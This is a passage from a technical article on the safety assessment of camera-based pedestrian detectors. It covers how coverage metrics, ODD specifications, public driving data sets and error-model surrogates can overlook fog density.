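How much of this a team finds depends on its members. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists the analysts' ability and the way they work together among the main influences on a HAZOP. It also warns of unreliable results when the boundary of the study is vague or there are too many or too few guidewords. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Molloy and McDermid suggest noting when a guideword only repeats an earlier result, as "less" may do after "no". In fog, this shortcut could lead a team that has considered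 a blinded detector to skip the case in which the detector still works but finds pedestrians too late.

### Starting from the camera's own weaknesses

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that starts from noise factors, influences that degrade a camera's output. The paper builds on an earlier catalogue of thirty such factors in five groups: differences between manufactured parts, ageing, usage, the environment and interactions with other vehicle systems.

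In the first stage, experts on the application, the sensor and safety decide which factors matter. They keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that only slow the camera down or cause it to lose frames. They then give each remaining factor a few possible states, such as normal, low or high for a lens scratch. They also record which factors tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions on the lens.

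The second stage combines these states into a grid of situations and removes impossible combinations. The usage grid has 108 rows and the environment grid has 12. In the third stage, each row becomes part of a safety requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 m away, under all the conditions in a given row. This is more precise than a general demand for robustness and gives testers a definite set of conditions to check.

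None of the 12 environmental rows contains fog. The environmental factors are sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low light, which all affect the camera itself. Fog affects the air in front of the camera, which may be why it is missing. Shahbeigi and colleagues intend engineers to extend the list using the operational design domain (ODD), so an ODD with visibility limits could lead them to add fog. Splitting each row into four visibility bands would turn the 12 rows into 48. But if the ODD also omits fog density, this procedure is unlikely to add it.

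Shahbeigi and colleagues illustrated the proposal with an assumed expert consultation, so their paper does not show whether a real panel would have added fog.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, such as camera detectors. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain that ISO recommends applying it whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model. The specification complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the latter of which covers faults. A useful description of a pedestrian detector's inputs would include both the weather in which the car may drive and details such as the distance at which the detector must find a pedestrian at each level of visibility.

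Abbaspour and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 also gives developers a reason to re-examine components they have treated as harmless. ISO 26262 rates hazards by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The ratings run from D, the most serious, down to A, followed by "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard that could cause severe injuries but that a driver could normally control is rated B if the situation is very common and QM if it is uncommon. Dense fog is uncommon in many places, so a hazard that arises only in dense fog could easily be rated QM.

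Under ISO 21448, a rare situation can still need investigation if it could hurt someone. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel within its ODD. If the perception software wrongly reports that the ODD conditions are met, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but found that it needed further assessment under ISO 21448. A system that fails to detect that fog has reduced visibility below the ODD limit would pose the same problem.

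### What a UN rule means for visibility

In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri show how a legal rule can set a limit in an ODD. They start from UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems, as it stood before OpenODD was released in 2025. The regulation allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h and sets a minimum forward detection range for each speed, which is 150 m at 130 km/h.

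Engineers then work out how operating conditions and sensor choice affect that range. If the range is too short in some condition, they must improve the sensors or restrict the ODD. Eichenseer and colleagues tried this in the CARLA simulator. A camera alone reached 204.8 m by day but only 135 m at night without a light source, so they excluded driving at 130 km/h at night. Adding a lidar raised the night-time range to 193.4 m, which would satisfy the rule.

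They list fog as another condition that shortens the range, but leave the measurements to manufacturers. Koschmieder's law gives a rough estimate of the effect. A camera detector that needs 20% of an object's contrast would reach 150 m only if visibility was at least 280 m. At a visibility of 150 m, it would reach about 81 m, and the car would have to slow to a speed that requires less range or hand control back to the driver. The rule in this example prescribes a detection distance, so the manufacturer has to work out the corresponding fog density.

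Public descriptions of an ODD can be much vaguer. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, compared national and international approaches and found that they agree on road geometry but differ on whether the ODD should include visibility. Shakeri (2024) summarised what Mercedes-Benz had published about Drive Pilot, a system that drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h and asks the driver to take over in "heavy fog". The summary doesn't define "heavy fog" as a distance, so readers can't tell whether Mercedes-Benz's limit is above or below the visibility of about 83 m that the assumptions used above would give at 60 km/h.

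## How is coverage measured, and what can full coverage miss?

Once a team has listed its conditions, it can count how many of them its tests include. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector against a list of four attributes with three values each:

- light: day, dusk or night
- road: straight, curve or junction
- distance to the pedestrian: near, medium or far
- occlusion: none, partial or heavy

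A cell is one kind of scene, described by one value from each attribute. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cells, and the team tests them all in clear air.

### Counting values and combinations

Single-attribute coverage is the fraction of listed values that appear in at least one test. Three tests could include all 12 values on the list, but if the only night test had a far pedestrian, no test would include a near pedestrian at night.

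Combinatorial, or t-way, coverage counts combinations of t values from different attributes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) gives the formula:

t-way coverage = valid t-way combinations in the data / all valid t-way combinations

With t = 2, the formula counts pairs such as "night, far". There are six ways to choose two of the four attributes and nine pairs of values for each, which makes 54 pairs. Every test contains six pairs, so nine well-chosen tests can include all 54.

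| What the team counts | Number possible | Fewest tests for 100% | Share of the 81 cells tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 12 | 3 | 4% |
| Pairs | 54 | 9 | 11% |
| Triples | 108 | 27 | 33% |
| All four values | 81 | 81 | 100% |

Teams often settle for pairs because the number of cells grows fast. Twenty attributes with three values each give 3.5 billion cells but only 1,710 pairs. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed pair coverage for driving data for this reason. In its example, adding one image of a cloudy, muddy, curvy road raises coverage from 6 of 21 pairs to 9. The calculation requires labels for every listed condition, so a team can't measure coverage of fog density if nobody recorded it.

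A related measure compares two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses it to find the share of combinations seen in operation that were absent from training. If road recordings contain all 54 pairs and the training data lack four, the share is 4/54, or about 7%.

One example of a combination may be too few. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) therefore set a minimum number of examples, n. They sort recordings into scenario categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and give them tags, such as "truck". If a tag occurs N times in a category, that combination scores N/n, up to 1, and coverage is the average score. They tried this on more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with 18 tags and 10 categories. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, but the rarest combination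 occurred only 12 times, so it would score 0.12 for n = 100.

A large data set can still have low coverage. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.97 million rows of simulation data for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The data fell into 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.4%. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains one scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly. A detector could therefore fail all 81 tests in the pedestrian example, and coverage would still be 100%.

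### Adding fog density to the list

Suppose somebody adds fog density to the team's list, with four levels: clear air and visibilities of 300, 100 and 50 m. Each of the 81 cells splits into four, making 324. All the tests were in clear air, so they cover only 81 of the 324 cells, and coverage drops from 100% to 25% even though the tests and the detector haven't changed.

The less demanding measures fall too, but not as far. The tests now include 13 of 16 single values (81%) and 66 of 102 pairs (65%).

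A team can also raise its coverage by reducing the number of cells it counts. Stefani and colleagues cut 55,296,000 cells to 192,000 by fixing two variables: the system's previous advice to the pilot and the other aircraft's climb rate. They had reasons for this, since the other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. But one test in each remaining cell would cover at most 0.35% of the original cells. When teams merge related conditions, Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting them again to check for new dangerous behaviour.

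In a similar case from the motorway study, de Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time fell into at least one of their ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100% without any new recordings. Their 18 tags describe only vehicles and their movements, so the 100% result for n = 10 gives no information about weather, although de Gelder and colleagues suggest weather tags as another possible set.

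Some published scores omit weather as well. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses an "ODD Coverage Score" to rate methods for generating test scenarios. The score averages six ratings: road types, vulnerable road users, road layout, interactions between road users, user control and regional traffic rules. A method that generates only scenarios on clear days could apparently still get the highest score.

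Coverage is therefore always measured against a list of attributes. An attribute missing from the list affects neither the number of covered cells nor the total, so no coverage figure can show that the list is complete. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends checking whether every cell of a grid contains data, but notes that this check can never be conclusive in an open world. It also recommends that developers plan for new situations during operation, for example by logging them.

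### Weighting cells by exposure and risk

Plain cell counts give rare kinds of scene the same weight as common ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters for test results, using the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers were reversed. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it would be 90.7%.

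Exposure-weighted coverage adds up the share of driving that takes place in each covered cell. Risk-weighted coverage also accounts for how often the detector fails in a cell and how serious the consequences are. The figures below are invented, with pedestrians assumed to be equally common in all weather and every miss equally serious.

| Air | Share of driving | Pedestrians missed | Share of all misses |
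|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Visibility 300 m | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Visibility 100 m | 0.7% | 10% | 9% |
| Visibility 50 m | 0.3% | 50% | 20% |

The team's clear-air tests cover 25% of the cells, 97% of driving and 65% of the risk. The untested share is therefore only 3% when weighted by exposure, but 35% when weighted by risk. The 65% figure depends on the table's miss rates for fog, which a team that has never tested in fog would have to guess. If it guessed that fog made no difference, its risk-weighted coverage would also be 97%.

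Averages can hide the same problem. The detector in the table misses half of the pedestrians in the densest fog but only 0.75% overall, which would satisfy a 1% limit. Wiesbrock discusses a similar case, in which a system meets its overall limit for overlooking people on railway tracks but exceeds it for people with dark skin. Applying the limit to each group separately fixes this, but for fog that is possible only if fog density is on the list.

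The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, wants data to be complete and also representative, meaning that conditions occur in the data as often as they should. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all values of a parameter, where P is the share a value should have and Q is its share in the data. Identical distributions score 0, and a score of 0.5 or more is a failure on their proposed scale. The formula can't be computed when Q is zero, so they replace empty values with one in a million. With that replacement, data with no fog would score about 0.25 against the driving shares in the table. That score is rated "moderate" and comes with a recommendation to collect more data, but a complete lack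 of fog seems to deserve a worse grade.

These coverage measures compare one parameter at a time, so a data set could contain the right amount of fog and the right amount of night driving but no foggy nights. Stefani and colleagues leave such gaps to a separate check of parameter pairs, and EASA also anticipates this check.

### The fine-grained ODD method

In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) at Fraunhofer combine cells with risk. Schleiß and another member of the team, Kurzidem, later co-wrote the 2023 fog-density study. The 2022 method has four parts:

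1. Start from the risk that is acceptable for the whole vehicle and derive a performance target for each neural network in the perception system.
2. Divide the network's possible inputs into cells along the dimensions of a fine-grained ODD, or μODD.
3. Distribute the tests across the cells according to risk, since testing everything is infeasible.
4. Work out how much coverage and confidence the tests must provide, and relate these figures to safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function must be.

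Suppose a vehicle is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and its radar detects 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The camera can then miss up to 1%. If the team distributes 24,300 tests in proportion to the amount of driving in each cell, the 81 cells with a visibility of 50 m receive 73 tests, fewer than one each. If it distributes them in proportion to the risk in the table, those cells receive about 4,900, or about 60 each.

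*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) had earlier used the μODD to calculate safe distances between vehicles. It considers two cars travelling at 25 m/s, where the car in front can brake at 1 g or more. The car behind needs a gap of 727 m if it may be on ice, but only 49 m if it can brake equally hard. Without separate cells for these conditions, every car would have to leave 727 m even on a dry summer day. Separate cells help only if the vehicle can observe or estimate which one it is in.

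A team also has to decide how finely to divide the ODD. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell, though Wiesbrock concedes that teams can hardly do this systematically. Given the FogDrive results, clear air and dense fog belong in different cells under this rule. But a team without visibility labels would see only that the detector sometimes fails in a cell where it usually succeeds.

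Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Sensors*, a description of the institute's services, also recommends dividing the ODD by the factors that affect an AI component's performance. This method depends on knowing those factors beforehand. If fog density is left out, no cell represents dense fog, and the risk calculation assigns it no tests.

### How many tests a cell needs

One successful test says little about how often a detector fails. If it misses a share p of pedestrians in a cell, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that n faultless tests leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

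(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A team that wants to show a miss rate below 1% in each cell therefore needs about 300 tests per cell without a miss, or 24,300 tests for 81 cells and 97,200 for 324. The tests must be independent, so 300 consecutive images of one pedestrian don't count as 300 tests.

Even a good detector would often fail this standard. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that allow some misses:

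n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p is the expected miss rate and p₀ is the limit, while a and b depend on the accepted chances of rejecting a good detector and passing a bad one. If both chances are 5%, a and b are 1.645. With p = 0.5% and p₀ = 1%, each cell needs about 3,100 tests, so 81 cells need roughly 250,000 tests and 324 cells need roughly a million.

Adding an attribute is therefore expensive, which gives a team a reason to keep its list short. Wiesbrock suggests using simulation to provide enough labelled tests, but simulated fog is weak evidence of the density at which a real detector becomes unsafe. Eichenseer and colleagues propose restricting the ODD before testing, which reduces the number of tests needed. In the example, excluding visibility below 100 m would remove 81 cells and 24,300 tests, provided the vehicle can recognise such fog.

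### What coverage can still show

Coverage measures can still be useful when the list of conditions is incomplete, because they reveal gaps within it. Stefani and colleagues used software that prints every untested combination, which engineers can turn into new scenarios. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares the conditions in a defined ODD with those in existing recordings to decide what data to collect next.

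Testing every case on a list can also reveal unexpected failures. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested a simulated shunting locomotive in four μODDs. They placed cubes of different sizes on or beside the track and ran 56 tests. The lidar software detected cubes with edges of 0.5 m but missed those of 2.5 and 3 m, because its default settings didn't group the laser points from large objects correctly. A team that assumed small obstacles were the hardest to detect might not have tested the large ones.

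A written list also makes a safety claim easier to check. A reviewer can look at a table of 81 cells and ask why visibility isn't in it, which is harder to do with a statement like "We tested the detector thoroughly". Stating the conditions that stayed constant helps too. Schäfer and Cichon specify a clear sky, clean air and a time between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so a reader can see that their tests provide no evidence about fog. The team in the example could do the same by reporting "100% of 81 cells, all in clear air".

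## How does fog density come to be left out?

A team can list fog and still end up with no record of how dense it was. This can happen in small steps that each look reasonable. Someone writes "fog" in the ODD without a visibility distance, someone else plans recordings in ordinary weather, and the people who label the images have no visibility reading to copy.

### Between the ODD and the data

A team can leave out fog density as soon as it writes its ODD. In its 2020 taxonomy, BSI asked only for a category, and Eichenseer and colleagues measured the effect of darkness in metres but left fog to manufacturers. Even if the ODD sets a minimum visibility, engineers still have to turn that limit into requirements for the detector, the images and the labels.

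Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked practitioners how they do this. Between December 2021 and April 2022 they held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, including test engineers, data scientists, product owners and a safety engineer. They sorted the transcripts by theme and discussed the results in a workshop with about 20 people, many of them interviewees.

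ODDs came up in all seven interviews. The interviewees wanted a standard way to write them and mentioned BSI's taxonomy, PAS 1883. Habibullah and colleagues concluded that it is hard to make a vehicle detect when it has left its ODD, because engineers must specify what the vehicle should detect and how accurately.

Breaking requirements down was the most widely discussed problem, raised by 90% of participants. One engineer described starting from a goal such as no more than one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among ever smaller parts of the system. Interviewees could often work out roughly how accurate the system had to be, but found it much harder to say what that meant for data and labels. Developers have to make that last translation, and one interviewee said that with so many translations, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

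Fog density could get lost between the data requirement and the labelling instructions. Suppose an ODD excludes visibility below 100 m. The detector's requirement might then be to find pedestrians at 50 m in any permitted fog, and the data requirement might be 300 independent examples with visibility between 100 and 150 m. If the labelling company's only instruction is to "tag the weather", nobody can check whether the team has those examples.

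Seven of the 19 participants also talked about traceability, the ability to follow a result back to its causes. They said it is hard to find the module responsible when a finished function performs badly, and they wanted links to scenarios and training data as well as to requirements. One interviewee's team responds to poor results in part of the ODD, such as night or snow, by selecting more samples from it. This works only if the labels identify that part of the ODD, so a team without visibility labels can't select more images taken in 150 m visibility.

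Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts, and some of the researchers worked for companies in the field. The engineers they quote mention night, rain and snow, but not fog. The study therefore documents the steps at which a detail like fog density can be lost, but it doesn't record a case where this happened.

### What public data sets record

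Companies rarely publish their own labels, but researchers can inspect public data sets. KITTI comes from five days of daytime driving around Karlsruhe in autumn 2011. Its paper, *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues), describes labels for each object's class, size, position and occlusion, but none for weather. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a data set of drives in Boston and Singapore, chosen to include sun, rain and clouds. Annotators wrote a short description of each scene and could have mentioned fog, but the paper gives shares only for rain (19.4%) and night (11.6%).

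In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) count the scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset by city and time of day, but not by weather. The data set's definition file, reproduced in the blog post *[Perception Data set] WAYMO Opensource Dataset*, does have a weather field, but its comment reads "Currently either Sunny or Rain", so a foggy scene would have to be labelled as one or the other. Almost half of the 1,000 training and validation scenes come from San Francisco, a city known for its fog.

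Two other data sets do label fog. For *BDD100K* (2018), Yu, Chen and colleagues collected 100,000 videos from American drivers and gave one image from each a weather tag. For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool deliberately recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night in Switzerland.

| Data set | Is fog labelled? | Category or quantity | Images of fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | No | – | None reported |
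| nuScenes | Only if an annotator mentioned it | Free text | None reported |
| Waymo Open | No | – | None reported |
| BDD100K | Yes | Category | About 0.1%; 23 of the 10,000 images with pixel-level labels |
| ACDC | Yes | Category | 1,000 of 4,006 |

Yu and colleagues show the number of foggy images only in a chart. The 0.1% figure comes from *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), and the count of 23 comes from Sakaridis and colleagues.

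None of the five papers describes a label for visibility in metres. BDD100K and nuScenes have labels called "visibility", but these describe individual objects, not the air. In BDD100K, they record whether an object is partly behind something else or extends past the edge of the image.

A broad category can make a hazard look harmless. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) trained a detector on BDD100K images tagged "clear" and tested it on images tagged "rainy". The score fell only from 27.8 to 27.6, but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found BDD100K images tagged as rain that showed clear or cloudy weather. A "fog" tag that covers everything from mist to dense fog could mislead in the same way. In simulated fog, a detector in the 2019 study kept 83% of its clear-air score at a visibility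 of 600 m but only 51% at 150 m, so its average score would depend on how many images the test set contained at each visibility.

ACDC, by contrast, includes only intense fog, because Sakaridis and colleagues selected the parts of their recordings that looked as different as possible from clear images. This makes it suitable as a hard test, and *ICM* (2026) still uses it as one. But a team can't use it to find the visibility at which a detector starts to fail, because it lacks thinner fog and doesn't give visibility measurements for the fog it includes.

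Newer labels are more detailed but still not in metres. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three people judged each of 503,875 images and graded visibility as very low, low, medium or good. These grades help sort images, but an engineer can't compare "low" with an ODD limit of 100 m. The grades may also be hard to assign on a short street. If the farthest building is 30 m away, it keeps 64% of its contrast at a visibility of 200 m and 80% at 400 m, and the two can look much the same to someone who has never seen the building in clear air.

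### Too little fog to change the result

If 0.1% of images show fog, a test set of 10,000 images contains about ten foggy ones. That is too few to change the average noticeably, even if the detector misses every pedestrian in them.

Evaluating the detector on the foggy images separately gives only a rough estimate of its miss rate, because these images contain so few people. BDD100K averages 1.2 people per image, so ten foggy images would contain about 12. If the detector missed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 5% to 57%. Splitting the 12 people among four levels of visibility would leave about three at each level.

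Abrecht and colleagues warn that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. Normal ways of building data sets don't account for this. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large data set whose training and test sets both follow the real-world mix of conditions such as road type, height of the sun and speed. This is a sensible way to estimate average performance, but it leaves fog as rare in the test set as on the road. The paper gives shares for daylight and for dry, wet and snowy roads, but none for fog, which can occur over all three surfaces.

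Combining data sets yields only a few more foggy images. *BTSeg* (2023) reports that one bad-weather benchmark has 121 of them, although its images were picked from four data sets, including BDD100K and two devoted to fog. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* used real photographs for rain and snow but computer-generated fog for its fog test. Computer-generated fog has a known density, but results from it may not carry over to the road.

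### No instrument on the vehicle

Labelling fog by visibility in metres requires a measurement or an estimate. KITTI's car carried four cameras, a laser scanner and a navigation unit. The navigation unit stored 30 values for every frame, including position, speed and acceleration, but none described the air. The nuScenes sensor list adds radar but also has no visibility meter.

A team could look up the weather afterwards, but *Weather research to improve Waymo Driver system* (Future Transport-News) notes that weather stations are typically at airports, where conditions can differ a lot from those in nearby neighbourhoods. Suppose the airport reports a visibility of 400 m while a street across town has 100 m. A pedestrian 40 m from the camera would keep 74% of the original contrast at the airport's visibility, but keeps only 30% on that street. Labels based on the airport's report would make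 the detector appear to fail in thin fog.

Old recordings lack visibility values because the cars had no instrument to measure visibility, but data from their existing sensors may be enough for a better estimate. Sun and colleagues found that fog, dust and rain can produce false lidar echoes, which they could often recognise because the returning pulse was weak and stretched out. Waymo has since used its cars as mobile weather stations to map fog, and it says its knowledge of weather helps it define its ODDs (Waymo, 2022).

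### Fog behind another feature

Density can also go unnoticed because another variable in the data explains the same errors. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 30% in fog, whatever the time of day. In the team's recordings, fog appears in 20% of the dawn images and in none of the midday ones. The miss rate at dawn is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, compared with 2% at midday. If the labels include the time of day but not fog, dawn appears to nearly quadruple the miss rate.

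Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a simple additive model, its size is:

false effect of dawn = effect of fog × difference in how often fog occurs

Here that is 28 percentage points × 0.2, or 5.6 points, which accounts for the whole gap. The team might respond by buying a camera that works better in low light or by excluding dawn from the ODD, but the vehicle would still miss 30% of pedestrians in fog at midday.

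Season can mislead in the same way if most of the foggy recordings come from autumn. So can the recording setup. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted their camera behind the windscreen in fog but in front of it in clear daytime weather, so any comparison between ACDC's foggy images and their clear counterparts includes the effect of the glass. They also made all their foggy recordings by day, so the data set contains no evidence about fog at night, which gave detectors particular trouble in NIST's simulations.

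Low contrast is a subtler case because fog causes it. An analyst who includes image contrast in an error model may predict the misses quite well and see no reason to look for fog. But a grey coat in front of a grey wall also has low contrast in clear air. The cause matters for the remedy because a vehicle can slow down when it enters fog but has no warning of the grey coat.

### Is fog too familiar to be an "unknown unknown"?

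Fog is well known to impair camera perception. Geiger and colleagues already planned to record it when they described KITTI, and BSI gave it its own category, so calling fog density an unknown unknown may seem odd. Whether it is one depends on where the density is missing.

For the ODD, the objection is largely right. People who write "fog" without a visibility distance know that fog varies, and any reviewer can ask them for a number. The objection also largely holds for missing labels, because a team can see that its data has no visibility column. But the team can't see whether the gap matters for its own detector, which might begin to fail at 300 m or at 50 m.

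The term "unknown unknown" fits better when fog density is missing from an error model. The analyst has a list of recorded features and a set of misses that those features don't explain. The analyst doesn't know whether the cause is fog density, dirt on the lens, the colour of a coat, glare from a wet road or something else. Kurzidem and colleagues used the term for a feature missing from their error model, even though they knew about fog.

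A US investigation of Tesla crashes in conditions such as fog and sun glare suggests that familiarity with fog doesn't prevent accidents. Familiarity does make fog density an easy test for methods that search for omitted features, because once a method shows that something is missing, an expert can guess fog within minutes and check. A condition that no expert would think of could cause the same unexplained errors and remain unidentified.

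## How can a simple model of the detector's errors reveal a missing feature?

When an error model lacks a feature that matters, such as fog density, the detector's errors vary more than the model predicts. An analyst can measure this extra variation without knowing its cause, as long as each image is labeled with the drive it came from. Finding the cause is harder, because the analyst has to rule out other explanations and then guess what is missing.

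### Extra variation in the error counts

Let Y be the number of objects that the detector misses on a drive, X the features that the team has recorded and Z a feature that it has left out. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits up the variation among drives that look identical on the team's list:

Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, Z) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)

Var is the variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average, and E is an average. The term beginning with E is the variation that would remain if the team also knew Z, and the term after the plus sign is the variation that Z would explain.

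Suppose 80% of a team's drives take place in clear air, where the detector misses 5% of objects, and 20% in fog, where it misses 45%. Each drive contains 100 objects, all drives match on every recorded feature, and the team did not record fog. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%.

If every drive were alike and the detector had a 13% chance of missing each object, the variance of the misses per drive would be 100 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 11. Most drives would have between 6 and 20 misses. Instead, the clear drives have about 5 and the foggy ones about 45, which gives a much larger variance:

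| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, within clear and foggy drives | 0.8 × 4.75 + 0.2 × 24.75 | 8.75 |
| Difference between clear and foggy drives | 0.8 × (5 − 13)² + 0.2 × (45 − 13)² | 256 |
| Total | | 264.75 |

The total is about 265, or 23 times what it would be if the drives were alike, and fog accounts for 97% of it. The team can find this excess by counting the misses on each drive, without fog labels.

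### Why single images don't show it

Now suppose the team takes 100 images from 100 different drives, with one object in each. The detector again has a 13% chance of missing each object, and the results are independent. The variance of the number of misses is therefore about 11, the same as if fog made no difference.

The detector's errors can reveal fog only when several objects share the same fog. If the detector misses one object on a drive, that drive is more likely to be foggy, so the chance that it misses another object on the same drive rises from 13% to 33%. A team that shuffles its images into one test set and discards the drive numbers loses this evidence.

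The number of drives matters more than the number of images. A team with five drives has a 33% chance of recording no foggy drives, however many images it takes. With 20 drives, the chance is about 1%.

The team also has to group the misses to match how the condition changes. If every drive passed through fog banks for a fifth of its length, each drive would have about 13 misses, with a variance of only 8.75. The team would have to count misses by minute instead of by drive to see the difference the fog makes.

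Grouping can also cause false alarms. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that data from the same recording, such as a KITTI drive or a nuScenes scene, are not independent. The 100 objects on a drive might be ten pedestrians, each counted in ten consecutive images. If the detector either finds a pedestrian in all ten images or misses them in all ten, the variance would be 47.5 instead of 4.75, even if every drive were in clear air. Counting each pedestrian once avoids this.

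### What the pattern can suggest

The extra variation may be larger for some objects than for others, which can narrow down the cause. Suppose half the objects on each drive are near and half are far, with the same overall miss rates as before.

| Distance | Missed in clear air | Missed in fog | Variance if drives were alike | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2% | 10% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
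| Far | 8% | 80% | 8.7 | 212 |

The actual variance is about 2.4 times the expected variance for near objects and 24 times for far ones. The team doesn't know what is missing, but it has reason to look for a condition that affects distant objects most. Fog and darkness beyond the reach of the headlights both fit. A drop of water on the lens fits less well, since it can blur near objects too.

An omitted feature can also affect the detector without adding unexplained variation to its errors. If all the foggy drives were at dawn and all the clear ones at midday, a label for the time of day would explain the whole difference in errors, and the variance due to Z would be zero. It would also be zero if fog had the same density on every drive. Finding no extra variation is therefore weak evidence that the list of features is complete.

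### Predicting a detector's errors with decision trees

An analyst can compare matching drives by hand when one or two features are recorded. With twenty features, hardly any two objects match, so the analyst needs a model that predicts how often the detector misses objects with given features. The analyst can use a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model trained to predict a neural network's errors or outputs.

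A decision tree is one kind of surrogate. It sorts objects with a series of questions, such as "Is the pedestrian more than 40 m away?" and then "Is more than half of the body hidden?". Each object ends up in a group called a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the average result for the training objects in that leaf. An engineer can read the questions and see which conditions led to a prediction.

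A single tree can change a lot when the training data change slightly. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split (*Error modeling for surrogates of dynamical systems using machine learning*, 2017). The forest averages the trees' results to predict a number and takes a majority vote to choose between classes.

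Adding trees to a random forest makes it more stable but can't make up for a missing feature. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2025) cites a proof by Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, that adding trees does not make them overfit. But if X is the forest's only input, the best it can do is predict the average for each value of X. In the example with identical drives, it would predict 13 misses for each drive, and the variance of 265 would remain.

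Decision trees also create sharp boundaries. A tree that splits at 40 m, for example, could give quite different predictions for pedestrians at 39.9 and 40.1 m. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) discuss a method that uses a decision tree to group inputs by quality and estimate the uncertainty of an AI model's results. A slight change in one feature can move an input into a group with a very different uncertainty, and they set out to soften these boundaries. An analyst who finds unexplained errors close to such a boundary should check whether the split caused them before looking for a new feature.

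A surrogate can connect a detector's errors with operating conditions only if its inputs describe those conditions. *Predicting Performance of Object Detection Models in Electron Microscopy Using Random Forests* (2025) used features from the output of the detector Mask R-CNN as inputs to a random forest. A forest like this needs no description of the scene, which makes it practical for estimating performance on new images. But if it predicts more errors because, for example, the confidence scores are low, an engineer still doesn't know whether fog, darkness or a dirty lens lowered them.

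### The first Fraunhofer surrogate

The Fraunhofer team built a surrogate of this kind a year before its fog-density study. Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assessment*, trained random forests to predict the output of the object detector YOLOv5. The inputs were features of the environment that they had selected as relevant to safety. The forests predicted three things:

- the detector's confidence score
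- how far the centre of its box was from the correct position
- how far the size of its box was from the correct size

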